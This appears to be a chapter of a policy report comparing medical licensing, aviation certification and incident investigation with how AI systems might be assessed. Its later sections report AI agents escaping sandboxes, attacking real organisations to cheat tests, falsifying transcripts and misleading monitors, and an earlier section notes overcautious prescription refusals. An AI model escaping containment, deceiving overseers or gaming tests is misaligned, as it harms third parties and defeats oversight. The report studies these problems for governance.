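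*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might help with the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. If researchers can find the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this in 2025 before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some tests the model did misbehave more often. Ordinary testing can't give an auditor this evidence. But researchers can't yet read most of what goes on inside a large model, so failing to find a dangerous pattern doesn't show that none exists. Littlewood and Strigini noted that mathematical proofs of software apply to a description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. An account of a model's inner workings would have the same limitation.

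Monitoring real use is the most direct of the three methods, because the evidence comes from the sessions that matter. That evidence also accumulates quickly. A model with 100 million sessions a day passes 30 million in about seven hours, whereas the A320 took decades to build its record. But the monitor still has to detect failures, and strictly the count restarts whenever the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit finding include the conditions under which it remains valid.

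A developer can limit the risk by releasing a model in stages. It might admit a small group of users first and open the model to everyone only after 300,000 sessions without a serious failure, which would put the rate below one in 100,000. Staged release works for failures people can notice and repair, such as bad code or a wrong refund. It can't safely measure how often a model helps someone start an epidemic, because the first failure might be the disaster the test was meant to prevent. For that kind of harm, a developer has to make its case before release, and testing can supply only part of the evidence.

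## Licensing a model the way doctors are licensed

No hospital can find out in advance how a new doctor will handle a case that comes up once in ten years. New doctors therefore treat real patients under supervision that is gradually withdrawn. Several health researchers and lawmakers want to approve medical AI the same way, and Utah has been testing a version of this since January 2026.

### How a doctor earns independence

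An American doctor graduates from an accredited medical school and passes the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The first step tests the science behind medicine, the second tests the care of patients, and the third tests whether the doctor is ready to treat them unsupervised. Most graduates take the third step during *residency*, three to seven years of paid training, mostly in hospitals. A senior doctor checks nearly everything a first-year resident decides. By the last year, the resident may run a ward overnight and phone for help only with the hardest cases.

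The state licence, which doctors obtain during or after residency, doesn't restrict them to one specialty, so a dermatologist could legally operate on hearts. The practical limits come from specialty boards, which certify doctors in one field, and from hospitals, which let each doctor perform only particular procedures. Hospitals also review the results and can suspend a doctor's permission to perform them, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. State medical boards investigate complaints, and can fine doctors, order retraining or take away their licences. A national database records these actions, so a doctor who loses a licence in one state can't hide it when applying in another.

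### The Flexner Report and the schools that closed

In 1910 Abraham Flexner, a former schoolteacher with no medical training, published a survey of the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation. Many were small businesses that admitted almost anyone who could pay and gave students little practice with patients, and Flexner wanted to reduce the number of schools to 31.

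The American Medical Association had started grading medical schools a few years earlier, and state boards increasingly refused to license graduates of the worst ones, so schools were already closing. The report sped up the closures and helped steer large donations to the schools that remained. The number of American schools fell from about 160 in 1904 to 85 in 1920. Medicine's standing rose because patients could assume that a newly licensed doctor had studied in a laboratory and at the bedside. But doctors also gained from having fewer competitors, so their higher incomes and prestige don't prove that care improved.

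Seven of the schools trained Black doctors. Flexner thought only two, Howard and Meharry, were worth developing, and the other five had closed by 1923. Most white schools would not admit the students who lost their places. Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the five schools could have trained about 35,000 more doctors by 2019. That projection is very uncertain, since it covers about a century and the schools might have failed anyway, but the loss was clearly large.

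Flexner judged schools mostly by their laboratories, money and entry requirements, and did not measure how well their graduates' patients did. Licensing rules for AI could repeat the mistake by requiring paperwork and staff that only a large company can afford. A small developer whose tool worked well in Navajo might then have to close for reasons unrelated to patients' health.

### Exam scores and real patients

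ChatGPT scored close to the pass mark of about 60% on practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) soon after its release in late 2022, and GPT-4 passed comfortably in 2023. Leading models now answer nearly every question correctly, so these exams can hardly distinguish a good medical model from a mediocre one.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these situations. They randomly assigned each person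 to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each group produced 600 responses.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

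Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the chats, partly because people left out symptoms. More than half of the total loss came later, when participants failed to pick out correct conditions the models had suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and people couldn't tell which to believe. Wording also mattered, as when two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

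Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When other AI models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

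The study has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 each to play a role, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. The models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether people using those models would also do better.

Trials with professionals give mixed results. Bean and colleagues cite one in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The best evidence that AI assistance helps comes from a study of almost 40,000 patient visits, which OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. OpenAI was studying its own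 product, which is a reason for some caution. The assistant also worked very differently from a chatbot, checking the clinician's notes in the background and showing a warning when something looked wrong, so nobody had to know what to ask. A licensing test would therefore have to cover the whole service, including the people who use it.

### Proposals for an AI residency

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed licensing medical AI much as states license clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical software as a device, an approach better suited to a tool with one narrow job than to a model that can discuss any illness. Under the proposal, a model would pass exams, work under supervision in approved hospitals and receive a licence for listed tasks. It would then be retested every year, and a board could put it on probation.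 An editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), called the proposal a "clever thought experiment".

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would work at a rural clinic that had lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to match the median score of recent human candidates on all three USMLE steps. It would then see patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a limited job, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing.

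Few leading models would fail the exam, so nearly all the protection would come from the supervised period. Bergman is right that this period should take place where the AI will work. Hospitals across the United States used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients in 2021, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

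The proposals differ on who would hold the licence. Bressman's plan would give the developer a licence for the base model, according to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. Bergman would license an AI for a particular setting, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, would license the company that runs the service. A similar bill, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would also require insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover.

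Bergman's approach fits the evidence best, since the same model did well or badly in Bean's study depending on who was using it. But it would be slow and expensive if every small clinic had to run its own trial. A regulator could reduce the cost by accepting results from similar clinics and requiring only a short local check.

Some legislators would skip most of these stages. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval.

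### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's first pilot is much narrower. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. State and federal law technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI checks a prescription database, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026),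 which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs. Doctronic's application relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is quite different from renewing a long-term prescription.

Utah later approved pilots by other companies, including Legion Health, whose AI also renews existing prescriptions. In September 2026 Nolla Health started a riskier pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), from ASCO AI in Oncology, describes the pilot's stages, which resemble Doctronic's.

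| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy; originally the first 250 patients | A doctor approves every prescription first; 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors review every renewal after the AI has issued it; the next 1,000 patients | The AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its work daily; 500 patients |
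| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

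That count is generous because it requires only one approval out of two. It still leaves 3% of recommended renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. But doctors also disagree with one another, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the independent evaluation that Utah has begun will be more informative.

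The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who don't need a doctor's attention, but it would also change the product the doctors had reviewed.

The sample is small for judging rare mistakes. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. And 250 prescriptions spread evenly over 192 drugs would be little more than one per drug. Utah has since improved the test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second stage only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

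Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The agreement's review plan lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for them.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. Evidence of benefits was lacking partly because the office planned to measure most of them in later stages.

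### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It argued that every prescription renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works.

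The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. It also noted that the board's role was advisory.

The state was probably right that the first stage was safe enough to continue, since a doctor had to approve each prescription. But the board's complaint about the vetting has some merit. Utah later removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to focus on drugs with established safety profiles and a low potential for abuse. The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office before approval.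 It would have been better to do this from the start.

Accountability is also weaker than it looks. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". To provide that accountability, Utah has every AI prescription go out under a licensed doctor's name. Yet in the original Doctronic agreement, the state promised not to enforce several of its conduct rules against a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber, so it might not discipline that doctor over a prescription.

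Patients can still sue, and the AI office requires companies in the pilots to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But it's unclear whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts "have not worked that out", according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

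Utah's AI office says that it does not license AI companies to practise medicine and that a pilot is not an endorsement. The office can end an agreement at any time. The waiver covers only state rules, so the FDA could still decide that one of these products is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### What health accreditors offer

Health accreditors have mostly chosen to examine the organisations that develop or use AI. URAC, an American non-profit, accredits both health care providers that use AI and companies that develop it. It looks at how they govern and monitor AI, manage its risks and define its uses. URAC advertises that the programme helps health systems ensure their tools are "safe, ethical, effective", but states on the same page that accreditation does not certify an AI system's safety or effectiveness. A patient who saw only the seal could easily believe that the system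 had been certified as safe and effective.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They advise hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, tell patients when AI affects their care, protect patient data, check tools for bias and keep monitoring them after installation. They also recommend training staff and sharing reports of AI safety problems confidentially.

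These programmes do for AI roughly what a hospital's credentials committee does for doctors, which is useful because a hospital can notice a tool failing on its own patients. But the committee can assume that any doctor who applies has already passed exams and completed a residency, while the hospital has no equivalent assurance for most AI tools.

### How far a model resembles a doctor

A doctor's exam works partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can work out why a patient's potassium is high can usually also understand a worried relative and notice that two messages describe the same headache. The exam doesn't test most of these abilities, but a good score makes them more likely. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues found that foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania with higher scores on the second USMLE step had fewer deaths among their heart patients. Models'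 abilities aren't correlated in this way. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's exam score on a condition and how well people did with its help.

Copying a model concentrates its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient a year with the same rare and dangerous combination of drugs, and each clinic's doctor has an independent 1% chance of missing it. About ten patients a year will come to harm. If the clinics instead all use one model, which has a 1% chance of having that blind spot, the average is still ten, but either nobody comes to harm or all 1,000 patients do. A second opinion from another copy wouldn't help, because it would have the same blind spot.

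Copying also lets a developer correct a mistake in every copy at once, whereas a medical board would have to find and retrain ten separate doctors. That advantage depends on somebody noticing the mistake early. Staged licensing helps by keeping the number of patients small at first. It would help more if regulators also limited how quickly a newly licensed system could spread.

Discipline works less well on a model than on a doctor because a model has no career to lose, whereas a doctor who harms a patient through carelessness may lose one that took more than a decade to build. Licensing the company, as ALEC proposes, partly solves this, because a company can lose money. But suspending a model's licence would be a much bigger step than suspending a doctor's. If the rural clinics in Bergman's example came to depend on one model, suspending its licence would close them all on the same day,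 so a regulator might hesitate to do it. The threat of suspension would not be credible until clinics had a backup, either a human or a model from a different developer.

Supporters of AI licensing can fairly answer many of these worries by pointing out that a regulator can test a model far more thoroughly than a doctor. A medical graduate answers about a thousand questions across the three USMLE steps, while a model can answer a million. An examiner can describe the same brain haemorrhage in 1,000 different ways and count how often the model wrongly tells the patient to rest. The examiner can also change only the patient's age, sex or accent and see whether the advice changes. No doctor would sit through this, and a doctor would remember the earlier versions of a case, whereas the examiner can give each version to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the others.

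This makes up for much of what the exam fails to predict, as long as the examiner knows what to vary. It doesn't replace testing with real people, because Bean's simulated patients behaved so differently from real ones. But those tests can be cheap. Paying all 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost less than £3,000, so a licensing board could reasonably require a similar trial before a company released a medical chatbot to the public.

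Even a thorough medical licence would cover only medical work. A frontier model might renew prescriptions perfectly and still help someone attack a hospital's computers, and no number of supervised renewals would reveal that.

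## Keeping an approval valid after changes and accidents

Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions passes its first 250 supervised cases in March, and in April its developer moves it to a newer base model. The doctors reviewed a version that patients no longer use. Doctors also change after they are licensed, but gradually, whereas a developer can replace every copy of a model overnight.

An approval can also turn out to have been wrong from the start, as the 737 MAX's was. The older fields have procedures for both problems, and AI has parts of those procedures.

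### How aircraft and ISO certificates stay current

Aviation regulators call this upkeep *continuing airworthiness*. A type certificate has no expiry date, but changes to the design need approval, and the process depends on the size of the change. A minor change, such as a new bracket for a reading light, has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or handling, and the manufacturer can usually approve it under procedures the FAA has accepted. The FAA itself must approve a major change and may amend the certificate. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine nearly the whole aircraft, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

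Manufacturers have good reason to prefer amending an existing certificate, because it reduces testing and can reduce pilot training for airlines. Boeing got the MAX certified in 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967, although 50 years of modest changes had produced a very different aircraft.

When the FAA finds a danger in aircraft already in service, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft of that type. The deadline ranges from "before further flight" to several years. One such directive ended the MAX's grounding in November 2020. It required airlines to install new MCAS software that compared readings from both sensors before flying a MAX again.

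ISO management-system certificates last three years. The certifier samples part of the system in a *surveillance audit* at least once a year and does a fuller audit before renewal. The company must report significant changes between audits, and the certifier can narrow, suspend or withdraw the certificate. This schedule suits policies and job descriptions, which change slowly, but not models, because a developer could release dozens of them before one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate expires.

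### A change control plan, step by step

An FDA procedure designed for medical software that changes often lets manufacturers ask the agency to approve a set of future changes in advance, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Without advance approval, manufacturers generally need a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that retrained its software every month might have to apply twelve times a year.

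Consider an imaginary device that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first.

1. **Describe the changes.** The company says it will retrain the software on images from two newer makes of scanner and adjust it to raise fewer false alarms. "Improve performance" would be too vague.
2. **Write the protocol.** The company sets out how it will collect images, retrain, test and release. It might require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in 1,000 scans that it kept out of training, and to do no worse than the approved version for any make of scanner or age group.
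3. **Assess the impact.** Software that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more small bleeds. The company explains how its tests would reveal this and what could go wrong if it made both changes together.
4. **Get approval.** The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once authorised, the plan counts as a "technological characteristic" of the device, so the company can't quietly rewrite it.
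5. **Make a change.** Six months later a retrained version finds 96% of the bleeds and meets the other conditions. The company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases it without a new application. If the version had found only 94%, the company could not have released it under the plan.
6. **Stop at the plan's limits.** If the company also wants the software to detect skull fractures, it has to apply again.

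The plan works because the device performs one task and the company can describe a bad update in advance. A frontier developer often can't, because it trains a new model partly hoping it will have abilities the old one lacked. But many updates are more modest, such as a cheaper version of the same model or a fix for unnecessary refusals, and an outside assessor could approve the tests for those in advance.

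According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotaging people's work, and that this conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. This is roughly a change control plan without a regulator, because METR could criticise the scope but nobody outside Anthropic could refuse to authorise it.

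### Twelve releases and one audit

If a developer releases a model every month and has one audit a year, the auditor can examine only one of the year's twelve releases before it reaches users. If each release is equally likely to introduce a serious fault, the next audit comes an average of five and a half months after the faulty release.

The quarterly tests that accompany AIUC-1 certification would cover four of the twelve releases and cut the average wait to one month. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because nobody has to argue about whether a change matters. But a developer that knows the dates can release its riskiest model the day after a test.

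Retesting only after a substantial change avoids this problem but requires a definition of "substantial". Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which is close to the FDA's approach.

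For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a cruder test. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure, but much less training than that can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a large developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model. The developer decides what counts as substantial modification and explains its criteria in its own framework. An auditor can check that the developer applied those criteria consistently, but a developer with lax criteria would still pass.

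Small changes also add up. Suppose a developer retests only when an update raises a model's failure rate by 10% or more, and each monthly update raises it by 5%. No update triggers a test, but after a year the rate is about 80% higher. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that an assessor examined, as should have happened with the 737.

Continuous testing would catch that drift. An automated system could ask a live model the same questions every day and raise an alarm when the answers worsened. But it would mostly find problems people already know about, because somebody has to write the questions. Brundage and colleagues propose combining all three methods. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review the developer again after major releases and serious incidents, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring.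 Findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them stopped being true.

Automatic expiry is the most useful part of that proposal, because a developer would have to get a finding renewed to keep advertising it. For this to work, customers would need a public register of current findings, since a PDF on the developer's website would look the same after the finding expired.

Another weakness of tying reviews to releases is that developers use their models internally first. METR (2026) considers periodic risk assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risks of misaligned models than assessments of one model at its public launch. In the summer of 2026, several models caused harm while their developers were still testing them, which supports this view.

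### How aviation learns from accidents

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Since 1975 it has been fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It can demand documents and testimony. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, but the NTSB decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. When a Boeing executive discussed the investigation of the 2024 panel blowout with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering.

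The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Transportation Department must respond formally within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Most dangerous mistakes don't end in a crash, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots about it, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

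NASA took over the FAA's confidential reporting scheme in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People now file around 100,000 reports a year.

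An investigation can only help if someone with authority acts on it in time. In aviation, the regulator grounds the aircraft if the danger is serious enough, but the FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX soon enough. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months after the analysis.

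### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

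METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. After the first problematic behaviour, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were the attackers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

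OpenAI investigated itself and also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and its own response to the incident was out of scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside researchers could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, which an accident investigator would certainly have asked.

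The blog flyingpenguin argues that investigators who work inside a company on its terms are not independent. It points out that the first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, after METR pointed out the gaps. METR, which unlike the NTSB needs a company's invitation to investigate, acknowledged that judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by its awareness that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, though it stood by its conclusions.

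### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had an open connection.

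In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. It notified them on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

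That first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic revised this assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real, and when researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints, it stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while gathering transcripts for METR.

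Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the correction shows how easily a company in a hurry can reach a comfortable conclusion about its own product. It also shows that preparing for an outside investigation can itself turn up evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader than its arrangement with OpenAI. It ran for an initial eight weeks, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information.

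In the follow-up, Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, an improvement that would not be enough for any aviation regulator to lift a grounding.

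Assessors can cause incidents too. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents it was testing, which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, and that none did any known harm. An accreditor of AI assessors should therefore check how they contain the models they test, just as a laboratory that handles dangerous germs has to show that the germs can't escape.

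### Reporting laws that did not apply

No law required OpenAI to tell California about the attack. A state emergency official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

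Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their work. METR later found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. These findings strengthen the case that the agents used deception. It is still debatable whether the agents also demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, and a developer's lawyers could dispute that long past Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reports.

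It is a basic mistake to make companies understand an incident before they can tell whether to report it. Pilots can report a near miss without proving that their mistake increased the risk of a crash. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, and that laws could let companies combine and anonymise reports.

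Aviation and AI also handle confidentiality differently. NASA hides the reporter's identity but publishes the account, so other pilots can learn from it. Illinois exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its agency will publish anonymised, aggregated information yearly from 2029. This protects the developer's secrets, but a rival with the same fault in its test environment could wait more than a year to learn of it. By contrast, Anthropic found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's public announcement.

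Voluntary disclosure can work when the victim notices the attack, and some people think it is working well enough. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case in which agents run by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for test answers. Both organisations published accounts that no regulator had required. Neely thinks each stayed honest because it was certain the other would publish. But two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the attacks.

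Officials have started to respond. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web) reports that the company now favours a stronger SB 53. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At the end of November, however, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted.

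Europe requires more reporting but has a similar gap in investigation. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A public board with those powers could investigate without a developer's invitation. It could still use the developer's engineers, as the NTSB uses manufacturers' engineers, as long as the board controlled the investigation's scope and final report.

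### What withdrawing approval would mean

In 1979 the FAA suspended the type certificate of the DC-10 for 37 days after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people. Airlines parked their DC-10s and flew other aircraft. The order worked because every airliner has a registration number and an operator that the regulator can find.

None of this is true of a model released as *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and modify. If an assessor withdrew its approval, websites could stop offering the model, and hospitals and banks could stop using it, but existing copies would keep working. Their users might never hear about the withdrawal, and those with bad intentions would ignore it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) mentions a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads.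 The paper calls for independent incident reporting for such models.

An assessor should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as irreversible. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the assessor might accept a weak safeguard if the developer monitors use and can switch the model off. For open weights, it should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The approval should apply only to the exact files the assessor tested, because a modified copy may behave quite differently.

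Hosted models pose the opposite problem. The developer could switch one off within minutes, but thousands of services that depend on it might stop too. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. The power would be worth having, but officials might be as reluctant to use it as a medical regulator would be to close Bergman's rural clinics. American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when they deferred criminal charges against KPMG over illegal tax shelters. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared destroying another large audit firm so soon after Andersen's collapse.

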